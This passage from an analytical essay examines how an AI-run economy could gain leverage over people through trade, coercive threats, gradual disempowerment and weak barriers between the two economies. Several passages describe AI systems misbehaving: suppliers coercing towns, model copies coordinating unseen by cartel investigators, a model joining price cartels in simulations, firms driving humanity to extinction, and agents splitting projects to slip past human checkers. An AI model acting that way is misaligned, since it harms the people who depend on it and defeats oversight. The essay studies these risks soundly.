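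Farrell and Newman argue that a state that controls a hub also needs the right institutions and legal powers to use it against others. The European Union had authority over SWIFT, whose main offices are in Europe, but it lacked a strong sanctions agency and could act only when its members agreed. The United States monitored internet traffic on a huge scale but mostly didn't cut other countries off, partly because it had few legal means to make technology companies do so.

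An AI-run payment or delivery network might not face these limits, since its managers would not need a vote in parliament. They would also see customers' orders, so they could learn who was short of stock before making a demand. But if people owned the network, a court could order the owners to keep it open.

### What a threat can extract

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much a powerful country can demand from foreign firms and governments. In the model, firms receive inputs before paying for them. If a firm refused to pay, the supplier would recover only part of the debt. The firm still pays if it would lose more from the supplier refusing to deal with it again than it would gain by not paying.

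Suppose a firm could gain 10 by cheating a software supplier but would then lose future business worth 8. The supplier won't deliver, although both would gain if it could trust the firm. The firm also borrows from a bank. It could gain 10 by cheating the bank but would lose future business worth 20. If the supplier and the bank would both drop the firm for cheating either of them, cheating both would gain it 20 and lose it 28. The firm therefore pays both, and the supplier can safely deliver.

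Clayton and colleagues call this a joint threat. They call a country a hegemon if it can coordinate many of its suppliers in this way. The joint threat makes the firm better off because it lets the firm buy more. The hegemon can ask for something in return, such as a higher price, a political favour or a promise not to buy from a rival.

The firm can refuse, so the hegemon can demand only so much. The firm must do at least as well by accepting the whole arrangement as by rejecting it, a condition called the participation constraint. The hegemon's "Micro-Power" over the firm is the most costly demand the firm would still accept. In an extension of the model, the hegemon also threatens to cut off any firm that refuses. Refusing then leaves the firm with less, so the hegemon can demand more. This threat is closer to the one the drug producer could make to the town.

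A hegemon may limit its use of power so that others keep dealing with it. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the multilateral institutions the United States built as a way to commit itself not to exploit its position too far. An AI supplier might want to make similar commitments, at least while its customers could still go elsewhere.

Some demands do the target little harm but benefit the hegemon a lot. For example, the United States pressed European firms to stop using network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In the model, such equipment is more useful to each firm when others use it too, so each firm that drops it makes it less attractive to the rest, including firms that the United States can't pressure.

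An AI supplier could use the same method. Say 100 firms buy from both it and a human-run competitor that needs 60 customers to survive. The AI supplier tells each firm to drop the competitor, which costs the firm 1. Each firm complies to avoid a larger loss, the competitor closes, and all 100 firms lose their outside option. A government would count the loss of the competitor as a cost, but a single firm would hardly notice its own part in it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger cite this gap between private costs and wider effects as a reason a hegemon may prefer to coerce firms rather than governments, although a government can sometimes influence firms that the hegemon can't reach.

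### The last alternative

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that specialisation and economies of scale raise the gains from trade with a hegemon but also make the hegemon hard to replace with other partners. They also find that its power rises disproportionately as it comes close to controlling the whole supply of an input.

A standard production function of the kind they use to measure such losses shows why. If a buyer's budget and the other suppliers' prices stay fixed, the fraction of its output that remains after it loses a supplier is:

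(1 − c)^(s / (σ − 1))

Here c is the share of the input that came from the lost supplier, s is the input's share of the buyer's budget, and σ measures how easily one supplier's version can replace another's. Suppose the input takes a tenth of the budget.

| Share that came from the lost supplier | Output lost if substitutes are poor (σ = 2) | Output lost if substitutes are good (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
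| 50% | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 21% | 6% |
| 99% | 37% | 11% |

If the supplier had all of the buyer's business, the buyer could lose all its output, because the formula treats every type of input as essential. The buyer gains most from using another supplier when it buys almost everything from one. With poor substitutes, moving a tenth of its purchases elsewhere cuts the buyer's possible loss from 37% to 20% if the supplier had 99% of its business, but only from 7% to 5% if the supplier had half. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become much more secure by diversifying a few key inputs, without breaking up much of world trade.

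The formula is too optimistic about the first weeks after trade breaks off, because it assumes the remaining suppliers can sell as much more as the buyer can afford. When Europe lost most of its Russian gas in 2022, other sellers could not quickly double their deliveries, and prices soared.

### Thirty against three

Suppose losing AI services would cost people 40 a year, and substitutes such as human programmers and older software would recover 10 of this. Losing human inputs would cost the AI side 15 a year, and substitutes would recover 12. The net loss would be 30 a year for people and 3 a year for the AI side.

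People gain 30 a year from trade, so they would accept any demand for less than that rather than be cut off. The AI side gains 3, so it would give up at most 3 to keep trading. But the AI side would be unlikely to get the full 30, because it would lose its own gain if it cut off trade. If the two sides bargained their way to an equal split of the combined gain of 33, each would be 16.5 a year better off than without trade, so people would hand over 13.5 of their 30.

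People might also doubt the threat and refuse, since the AI side would lose 3 by stopping trade and gain nothing directly. A supplier with many customers has a better reason to carry out the threat. If it lost 3 by cutting off one town, and this persuaded the next town to hand over 13.5, it would gain overall.

These losses are amounts, whereas Bhattathiripad and Veetil compare losses as shares of output. If the human economy produced 1,000 a year and the AI economy 100, each would lose 3% of its output if trade stopped. The amount a side would lose determines how much it would give up to avoid a break in trade, but the share is a better guide to how long it could endure one. If the AI economy then grew to 1,000 and its trade with people stayed the same, its loss would fall to 0.3% of output and it could endure a break almost indefinitely.

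Several things could change the balance. The last column of the table again assumes that the two sides bargain until they gain equally.

| What changes | People's loss in the first year | AI side's loss in the first year | What people hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 3 | 13.5 |
| People have reserves that cover everything for six months | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| A rival AI supplier keeps selling and recovers another 20 for people | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
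| People block most of the AI side's substitutes, which now recover only 2 | 30 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Substitutes take six months to arrive on both sides | 35 | 9 | 13 |

The rival supplier helps people most in this example, and unlike the reserves, it doesn't run out. Reserves also suit some goods better than others. A town can store antibiotics, spare parts and copies of its software, but it can't store the repairs that software will need next year.

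The ratio between the two sides' losses can be a poor guide to how much one side will hand over under threat. When substitutes take time to find, the ratio falls from ten to one to less than four to one. Yet people hand over almost as much as before, because the difference between the losses falls only from 27 to 26.

After a break in trade, the dependent side can reduce its losses over time. If people trained programmers and rebuilt their own systems until substitutes recovered 35 of the 40, their yearly loss would fall to 5. Before a break, the potential loss usually grows. As programmers retire and nobody replaces them, the 10 that substitutes could recover might shrink to 2, and people would then stand to lose 38.

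*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a sequence in which countries first set targets for strategic supply, factories and buying habits then adapt over the long run, and only after that can a rival threaten a trade crisis. A well-chosen target can prevent coercion while restricting trade as little as possible, but a country has to choose it before its economy adapts. Without such a target, a hospital that buys the cheapest antibiotic has little reason to pay for a spare plant that would protect the whole town.

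### What each side could withhold

At present people have the stronger bargaining position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, applies the work of Hirschman, Farrell and Newman, and Clayton and colleagues to the inputs that AI needs. It describes concentrated control of the inputs to such a widely useful technology as a durable form of economic power. It focuses on states that could use this control against other states, but a state could presumably also use it against an AI-run firm that had no other supplier.

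The next table extends the idea to both sides. The AI side's part of it is conjecture, and the timings are rough guesses.

| What one side could withhold | Who would hold it | How soon a cut-off would hurt | What the other side could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | People, now | Within hours | Its own generators, or a site in another country |
| New chips | People, now | Over several years, as old chips wear out or fall behind | Stocks, smuggled chips, more efficient software |
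| Courts | People, now | At the first broken contract | Payment in advance, or dealing only with trusted partners |
| Bank accounts and payments | People, now | Within days | Cryptocurrency or barter |
| Software upkeep | AI systems, perhaps later | Within weeks, as faults and security holes pile up | Older software, and programmers if any remain |
| Research | AI systems, perhaps later | Over years, except in an emergency such as a new disease | Published results and human scientists |
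| Logistics | AI systems, perhaps later | Within days, once shops run out | Dispatchers with telephones and paper lists |

Each of these threats has a different weakness. A power cut would stop an AI economy at once, but it would also shut down the software of any hospital that relied on the same data centre. A ban on new chips would do less harm to bystanders, but the AI side could carry on for years with the chips it had while it built its own chip factory. Withholding research would worry a government facing an election within months far less than empty supermarkets would.

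The value of human courts and money to an AI economy depends on what it wants from people. If it bought most of its goods from other AI systems, it could settle those accounts in its own currency. But if it needed a building permit or copper from a human-run mine, it would still have to deal with institutions that people control.

The AI side could also end up without substitutes, as the town did when its drug plant closed. An AI economy that could always buy cheap electricity from people might never build its own power stations. People could keep some leverage by remaining a cheap and reliable supplier, much as Germany gained influence by paying Bulgaria well. This would work only if the AI side needed a long time to replace them.

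### Whether suppliers would act together

The example treated each side as a single party, but neither would be. Clayton and colleagues give the case of natural gas, where control of one variety brings little power because buyers can switch to another. But a joint threat to withhold every variety is very powerful, because many industries can't do without gas.

Suppose four AI suppliers each provide a quarter of the services in the example. If one stopped selling, people would lose services worth 10, but the other three might replace 9 of that, leaving a loss of 1. If all four stopped, people would lose 30. The losses that each supplier could cause alone add up to only 4, so most of the suppliers' leverage comes from acting together.

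Each supplier also has a reason to keep selling when the others stop. If the other three withheld their services, the fourth could charge desperate customers several times its usual price. In Andon Labs' simulated vending markets, Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels but also broke agreements with its rivals. Only snack prices were at stake there, and jointly refusing to serve a country would be a much bigger step.

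AI suppliers might not need an agreement to act together. If all four ran copies of the same model, the copies could react to a new law in the same way and stop selling on the same day without communicating, so cartel investigators would find no messages between them. It is unknown whether copies with different owners, instructions and customers would behave so alike.

Competing suppliers can also depend on the same hub. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. If four AI firms rented their computers from one company, a buyer could still switch between them in a dispute over prices, but would lose all four if that company cut them off. A town that wanted an independent second supplier would have to ask whose model that supplier used and where its computers were.

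People have the same trouble acting together. If one government banned chip sales to an AI-run firm, another might welcome the business, and a power company in debt might not want to lose its best customer. The 12 that the AI side recovers in the example could come entirely from people who kept selling. To raise the AI side's loss from 3 to 13, people would have to persuade most of these sellers to stop, and each seller would want something in return.

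## How could influence spread without any threat?

Threats are hard to organise, because when a supplier cuts off a customer, its rivals can take the business. But trade can change what people do even if nobody wants power over anyone. In the town with the AI-run drug supplier, for example, councillors began to worry about how the supplier would react to a new by-law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that spillovers like this could be enough on their own for people to lose control of the economy and the state.

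### When AI does the work and the shopping

People steer an economy mostly without meaning to. A bakery loses customers if it sells stale bread and loses bakers if it mistreats its staff. If that isn't enough, people can strike, organise a boycott or ask the government to step in.

Boycotts and strikes work only if businesses need people. Suppose people make 80% of a parcel company's purchases. If half of them boycott it, the company loses 40% of its sales. If AI systems make 95% of the purchases, the same boycott costs it only 2.5% of its sales. And if the company has no human staff, people can't put pressure on it by striking.

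The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has roughly six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today.
2. This is partly because people direct them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and taxes.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it.
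4. Firms and governments that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases carry less weight.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. Money buys political influence, laws affect who makes money, and culture shapes both, so people may be unable to use the state to correct the economy.
6. Eventually people can no longer change course.

None of these steps requires an AI that wants power. The fourth is the most disputed, since a firm might keep serving people simply because they own it.

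Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy does, like the comfortable pensioners in Matthew Barnett's forecast of a peaceful transition. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, for example because machines have outbid them for land. The first can lead to the second, since people with no say over how land is used can't do much about its price.

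Either condition could be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

### Making things for machines

Trade can redirect what people produce. Suppose a workshop in the town repairs wheelchairs for $50 an hour, and the drug producer's data centre offers it $80 an hour to build server racks. The workshop switches to racks, and anyone with a broken wheelchair must now pay $80 an hour too. The data centre only placed an order, and the workshop's owner is better off. If this happens in thousands of workshops, apprentices will learn to build racks, and the council may widen the road to the data centre before the one to the hospital.

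In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes this much further. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every change is good for profits, but the company ends up serving no human purpose.

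Such companies could be one another's only customers, as in Korinek's machine economy. A steel company might trade its steel for a robot company's mining robots, and both could keep growing even if nobody else wanted either product.

Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately create a loop of companies that serves no one, because nobody has a reason to pay for it. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies. People would also remain the "stockholders of last resort", because somebody put in the first money, however many funds own each other. But a long chain of companies could drift away from what people want. As an illustration, if each of a hundred layers of companies passed on 99% of what the layer before it wanted, only 37% would be left at the end, assuming that the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

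*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a similar economy with a worse ending. Software takes over the management of companies in nearly every industry, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions.

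People get cheap goods throughout, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Even company boards can't tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

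Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In the third, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down a single company would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition among all the companies.

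Alexander expects ownership to keep most companies tied to human wants, with exceptions arising only by accident. In Critch's story, by contrast, boards and shareholders still exist but no longer guide the firms, whose real objectives are whatever their training produced.

Critch's story doesn't fully explain its ending. If people still own the firms and receive the profits, a food shortage makes food expensive, and growing it becomes profitable. So people must first have lost their money, or the firms must have stopped obeying their owners.

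A board could lose control of even an obedient AI manager. Suppose each consultation with the board delays a deal by a day, and rival managers don't consult their boards. The board might tell its manager to stop asking, although every board would prefer that all managers kept asking. The owners would then learn about the manager's decisions only afterwards, if at all. That explains how owners could lose touch with their firms, but not why they would fail to act once food ran short.

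### A government that lives on AI taxes

When AI replaces workers, a government loses the taxes on their wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour earns 60% of all income, the government can raise at most 46% of GDP by taxing labour. The limit falls to 18% if labour earns 20%, and to just under 5% if labour earns 5%.

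Irwin and colleagues would make up the difference by taxing consumption, including people's use of AI models. But if people live mostly on state payments, a sales tax only returns some of the state's own money. New revenue then has to come from AI-run businesses or their owners, so the government has a reason to accommodate those businesses.

Political scientists have studied a similar dependence in rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil instead of from their citizens' work. The theory is that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers can ignore them. Irwin and colleagues list Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and write that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose citizens are mostly well off but don't elect their government, which makes it a better illustration of relative disempowerment.

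*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that hundreds of studies since 2001 have examined whether natural resources harm a country's politics. An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption.

Countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so an oil-rich monarchy might have stayed a monarchy without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore looked at changes within each country over time. They found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy.

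Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Andersen and Ross think this is because foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries captured them in the 1970s. Lall (2017) used statistical methods to fill in missing data and reached the same conclusion.

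The economic version of the resource curse has weaker support. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, report that about 40% of papers find that resources slow growth, 40% find no effect and 20% find that they speed it up.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political harm comes from the government getting the money. Taxing AI firms and sharing out the proceeds could then do the same harm, because the tax would give the government the same kind of income. But the evidence is mostly about autocracies that stay autocracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and still is. A country with strong elections might handle AI revenue equally well, which is a reason to set up the tax while voters still have influence.

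Some experimental evidence also suggests that taxes make people demand a say in government. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city, where most residents had never been asked to pay formal taxes. The share who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%, and the share who attended the government's town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of its work rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%.

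This supports one half of the rentier theory, that people demand more from the state when it taxes them, but it doesn't show whether the state responds to those demands. It also suggests that the owners of heavily taxed AI firms would want more say in government, as would the AIs if they owned their earnings.

AI revenue is riskier than oil revenue because an oilfield can't move abroad. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by shifting their intangible assets to low-tax countries. A finance minister who depends on tax from such a company may cut its taxes before it asks.

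### Lobbyists and advisers

AI-run firms could also seek influence openly, as other companies do. Suppose a by-law would cost the drug producer $200,000 a year and bring each of the town's 20,000 residents $20 worth of cleaner water. The residents would gain $400,000 in total, but few would give up an evening for $20. The producer, however, could justify spending up to $200,000 a year on lawyers, studies and campaign donations.

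AI could worsen this imbalance by making lobbying cheap. If a legal challenge costs $5,000, a firm will ignore any rule that costs it less than that. If AI can prepare one for $50, the firm can challenge nearly every rule. But the residents could use AI too, so the outcome depends partly on whether theirs is as good.

Governments may also favour AI firms without being lobbied. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) imagines a scenario in which governments, desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals, give the AI industry its own, looser rules. AI companies can then buy other companies more easily, and much of the energy and logistics industries ends up inside this separately regulated economy. Carvalho presents the scenario as unlikely but catastrophic.

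Influence can also spread through advice. Officials might buy an AI service to help them draft laws and check budgets. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power over events at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a town clerk checks every recommendation in the first year but only one in twenty by the fifth. The AI now in effect makes 95% of the decisions, although its formal powers have not changed. A safety test before the first year would miss this, because it would measure the harm from one answer to a clerk who was still checking.

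### Losing the skills to stop trading

A town that wants to stop buying from an AI economy needs people who can do the work instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. A student who would need ten years to become a surgeon has to guess what surgeons will earn by then. If enough students expect AI to drive that pay down, a shortage of surgeons can begin long before any machine can perform surgery.

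Suppose the country around the town has 100 pharmaceutical chemists, spread evenly in age over a 40-year career. If the universities stop training new ones, 50 are left after 20 years and none after 40. Restarting the training also gets harder, because the remaining chemists would have to leave the few working plants to teach.

Carvalho thinks this could weaken the case for trade based on comparative advantage. People who make that case usually treat human abilities as fixed and ask which jobs AI would leave to humans. But if people invest less in learning and have fewer skilled people to learn from, they may get worse even at those jobs. Carvalho calls this a "human productivity collapse". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call growing dependence on AI for mental work that people used to do themselves "enfeeblement".

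People keep some skills even after machines become better at them. Millions still play chess, for example, because they enjoy it. But few people would spend ten years learning to run a pharmaceutical plant for fun, so that skill is more likely to disappear.

A town without those skills may avoid a dispute with its supplier even if nobody has threatened to stop deliveries.

### Owners, voters and their own AIs

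Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, agrees that people may do almost none of the work in future but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AIs could invest for them, so people wouldn't need to understand the markets. If AIs did keep wages, competition among cheap copies might hold wages down to the cost of running a copy. People could also tax AI income at more than 50%. If AIs earned 80% of all income and people earned 20%, a 50% tax on AI income, paid out to people, would leave AIs with 40% and people with 60%.

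High incomes would also preserve people's influence outside the economy. AI might write most of the books and films, but people would choose which ones to pay for. In politics, everyone could have an AI that read every bill and looked after their interests. Davidson thinks people could gain more control over what happens by handing decisions to an AI that really shares their aims, much as they can by hiring a good lawyer.

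The tax argument depends on a government being willing to impose the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be. Many people also own no shares, and those who do rely on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends loses both her savings and her income if the state stops protecting her shares.

Davidson accepts much of this and expects power to concentrate among a few people. Governments that no longer need workers have less reason to please them, but the heads of a few governments and AI companies would still be in charge. These leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which all people lose power, even though AI does what it is told, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe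 caused by disobedient AI.

For most people, it may matter little whether a few billionaires hold power or nobody does. A baker whose vote no longer counts has lost her influence either way. But the remedies differ, because antitrust law and fair elections can limit billionaires, whereas they may do little about a system that nobody runs.

Formal authority can also outlast real power. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of the English monarchy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but became figureheads with little room to act. The example doesn't show that rulers can lose power without a fight, because Charles I was beheaded in 1649 after a civil war and James II fled the country in 1688.

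Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as money buying laws that bring in more money, but not feedback that slows it down. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening, form movements and fight back, and that the expectation of powerful AI could cause major upheaval before it arrives.

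This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but resistance has to come in time. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, and governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Davidson is more hopeful, because a slow process gives people time to study the problem and use AI to help solve it, though this works best if they act before experts such as the chemists have retired.

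Davidson also describes a scenario in which everyone loses. About twenty AI companies in several rival countries compete, and AIs that flatter their users sell better than truthful ones. People come to accept AIs spending resources on their own projects, and those who object use AI less and fall behind. Owners keep their legal rights but no longer want to use them. Arbel and colleagues, who favour letting AI-run corporations hold property, also think protection against disempowerment has to be political.

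### Telling the two views apart

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Both measures would be useful, but Davidson also expects AI to do nearly all the work, so a rise in either would not show which view is right.

The second number could also miss much of the shift in influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less and less, influence could shift even though a person still signs every order.

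It would be more informative to see what happens when people and AI-run businesses want different things.

| Test | If people keep their influence | If they are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters want a rule that would cost AI-run firms money | The rule passes and the firms obey it | Governments of every party weaken or delay it |
| Shareholders want dividends instead of more data centres | The firm pays them | The firm keeps building |
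| AI taxes replace taxes on wages | Public spending still follows what voters want | Spending shifts to what AI-run firms need |
| A town stops using its AI supplier for a week | People and older systems fill the gap | Essential services fail |

If a few large shareholders could get a dividend in the second test, but companies kept defeating popular laws in the first, that would support Davidson's forecast of power in a few hands. If even the largest shareholders couldn't get a dividend, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. A single case would prove little, since human managers also ignore shareholders and human-run companies also defeat popular laws. Researchers would need to compare how often these things happen with how often they happened before AI ran the firms, so someone needs to start keeping records now.

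The last test is possible before there is a large AI economy. A hospital could try a week without its AI systems this year, while the people who used to do the work still remember how.

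## Can the two economies be kept apart, and at what cost?

If ordinary trade can shift influence without any threat, people might want a barrier between the AI-governed economy and their own. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with each other. They classify these economies by origin (designed for a purpose, or grown by accident as people adopt agents) and by permeability (how much crosses the boundary with the human economy).

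Andon Labs' simulated vending market was designed and almost sealed, since nothing the agents sold in it reached a real customer. If a university let agents trade the electricity for its buildings, that market would be designed but permeable. An agent economy that is both accidental and permeable is just agents taking part in the human economy. An accidental agent economy could also be partly sealed if people and agents found it hard to deal with each other. For example, an agent that can't open a bank account will have trouble paying a plumber.

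### A boundary that nobody controls

Agents in a fully sealed economy might design a better antibiotic, but the town couldn't buy it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that such an economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which use ordinary money. Any useful barrier must therefore let some trade through.

They expect an accidental and permeable economy because companies are already releasing agents for research, robotics, shopping and much else. Shared technical standards let these agents find each other and do business, so an economy can form without anyone deciding to create one.

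No single company or government can decide how permeable the boundary between the two economies will be, because that depends on what all the others do. Suppose each of 100 banks could earn $1 million a year by letting AI agents open accounts, but each bank that did so would add $30,000 a year to every bank's expected crisis losses. Each bank gains by allowing the accounts, because it earns $1 million and adds only $30,000 to its own expected losses. If all 100 banks allow them, each earns $1 million but has expected losses of $3 million. A bank that refused while the other 99 went ahead would give up the $1 million and still have expected losses of $2.97 million.

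### Money that only agents can spend

Agents could use their own currency, like the one in the holiday auction, for the many small deals they make with each other. Anyone converting it into dollars would have to use an exchange that people supervised.

Suppose agents hold 100 million tokens worth a dollar each, and the exchange pays out at most $1 million a day. If all the agents try to sell at once, only 1% of the money can leave on the first day, so people have time to find out what went wrong. But a pension fund that had bought 20 million tokens would still lose $10 million if the price halved.

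Also, a separate currency protects the town only against financial shocks. It wouldn't help if the town's supplier refused to deliver medicines, or if AI firms outbid the town for electricity.

Agents could evade the exchange by bartering, perhaps swapping computing time for data, or by using money that no regulator supervises. *The Agent Economy* points out that anyone, including a program, can generate a pair of cryptographic keys and start trading on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party runs) without permission from a government or bank. Agents would gain more from avoiding the official exchange if its rules were stricter.

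Tomašev and colleagues also suggest many small currencies, each for one community or purpose, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread. They take the idea from the local currencies some communities already use. The strictest kind can't be exchanged for other money, and a looser kind can be exchanged up to a low limit. If a fault ruined the currency of one town's delivery agents, the next town's agents could carry on, unless they ran on the same model and had the same fault.

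Governments have tried something similar with capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders. For much of the 1990s, Chile made many foreign investors deposit 30% of their money at the central bank for a year without interest. At an interest rate of 5%, the lost interest came to about 2% of the money they had left to invest. The cost was the same whether that money stayed in Chile for a month or ten years, so it barely mattered to someone building a factory but could wipe out the profit on a short-term investment. This gave investors a reason to disguise short-term investments as something exempt.

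Capital controls more often than not don't work in practice, and they work only in countries with particular characteristics, according to *Capital Controls* (Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2018). The paper put the results of nearly 40 empirical studies on a common scale, and in one version gave more weight to the more rigorous ones.

AI agents may well be better than bankers at finding loopholes. But capital controls depend on banks and investors reporting honestly, while the designers of an agent currency could build the limits into its software. Agents would then be unable to break the currency's rules, though they could still switch to another currency.

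### Slowing trade down

A market could also collect orders and settle them once an hour instead of instantly. Everything would still cross the barrier, but people would have time to step in. The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 shows what can happen when a market moves too fast for that.

*Flash Crash report released* (2010) presents the official account, by staff of the two American market regulators. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

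High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first, then started selling too, mostly to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's software sold faster as volume rose, even though few of these trades involved a buyer who kept the contracts.

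No trading program had to malfunction for this to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it. The market looked busy, but the firms whose business was buying and quickly reselling never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. That was less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell, so these firms were never going to absorb the sale.

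The shock reached the stock market through traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. In four and a half minutes, the futures fell by more than 5% and a large fund that tracks the same index fell by more than 6%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could still place orders, and an auction then set a new opening price. Prices steadied and soon began to recover.

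A different kind of pause made things worse for individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and some of these firms then left the market altogether. Other people's sell orders kept arriving, but hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only prices left were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had started. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

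The five-second halt stopped all trading in the futures market at once, while the firms' own pauses removed buyers from a market that stayed open. A halt in trade between AI agents and people would therefore have to cover all closely linked markets, or traders could spread the shock through those still open. That month, the SEC, the American stock market regulator, described plans to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far.

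The right length for a halt is also hard to know in advance. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought that the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short after a big piece of news. If AI agents stopped selling food because of a fault in their model, a five-second halt would achieve nothing. The harm from a week without deliveries also could not be reversed in the way that an exchange can cancel a share trade.

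Speed limits are easy to evade if they apply to each agent separately, because one owner can run a thousand agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this problem, known as a Sybil attack, when they consider how to share out resources. One defence they describe is to make each account holder prove that they are a unique human, for instance with an iris scan. That could work for personal assistants, which have human owners, but not for an AI that owns itself. Traders could also avoid the limits by moving to a faster market in another country.

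### A fence around the market

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping agent markets apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would receive outside data only through approved channels. People would check the agents' code, payments and messages before these took effect outside the market. In an emergency, the operators could slow or stop the market.

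Such a fence lets through whatever the checkers approve. Suppose the agents produce 10,000 items a day and ten people each spend eight hours checking them. They have about 29 seconds per item, which is enough to spot a payment to the wrong account but not a flaw in a drug's design. The checkers will soon approve nearly everything, like the town clerk who stopped second-guessing the AI's advice. Automated checks could pick out the items that most need human attention, but people would then depend on those checks.

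An agent could also get a large project past the checkers by splitting it into small, harmless-looking pieces. Some influence would pass through the gate even if every item was exactly what it seemed. For example, if a town received excellent budget advice every week, its officials could forget how to write a budget themselves.

Since 2019, Britain has required a similar separation within its largest banks, which must keep household deposits in a separate company from most of their investment banking so that trading losses are less likely to reach savers. The Independent Commission on Banking, which proposed this rule in 2011, forecast that its reforms as a whole, including stricter capital rules, would cost banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year. The benefits are harder to measure because there has been no crisis like that of 2008 since the rule took effect.

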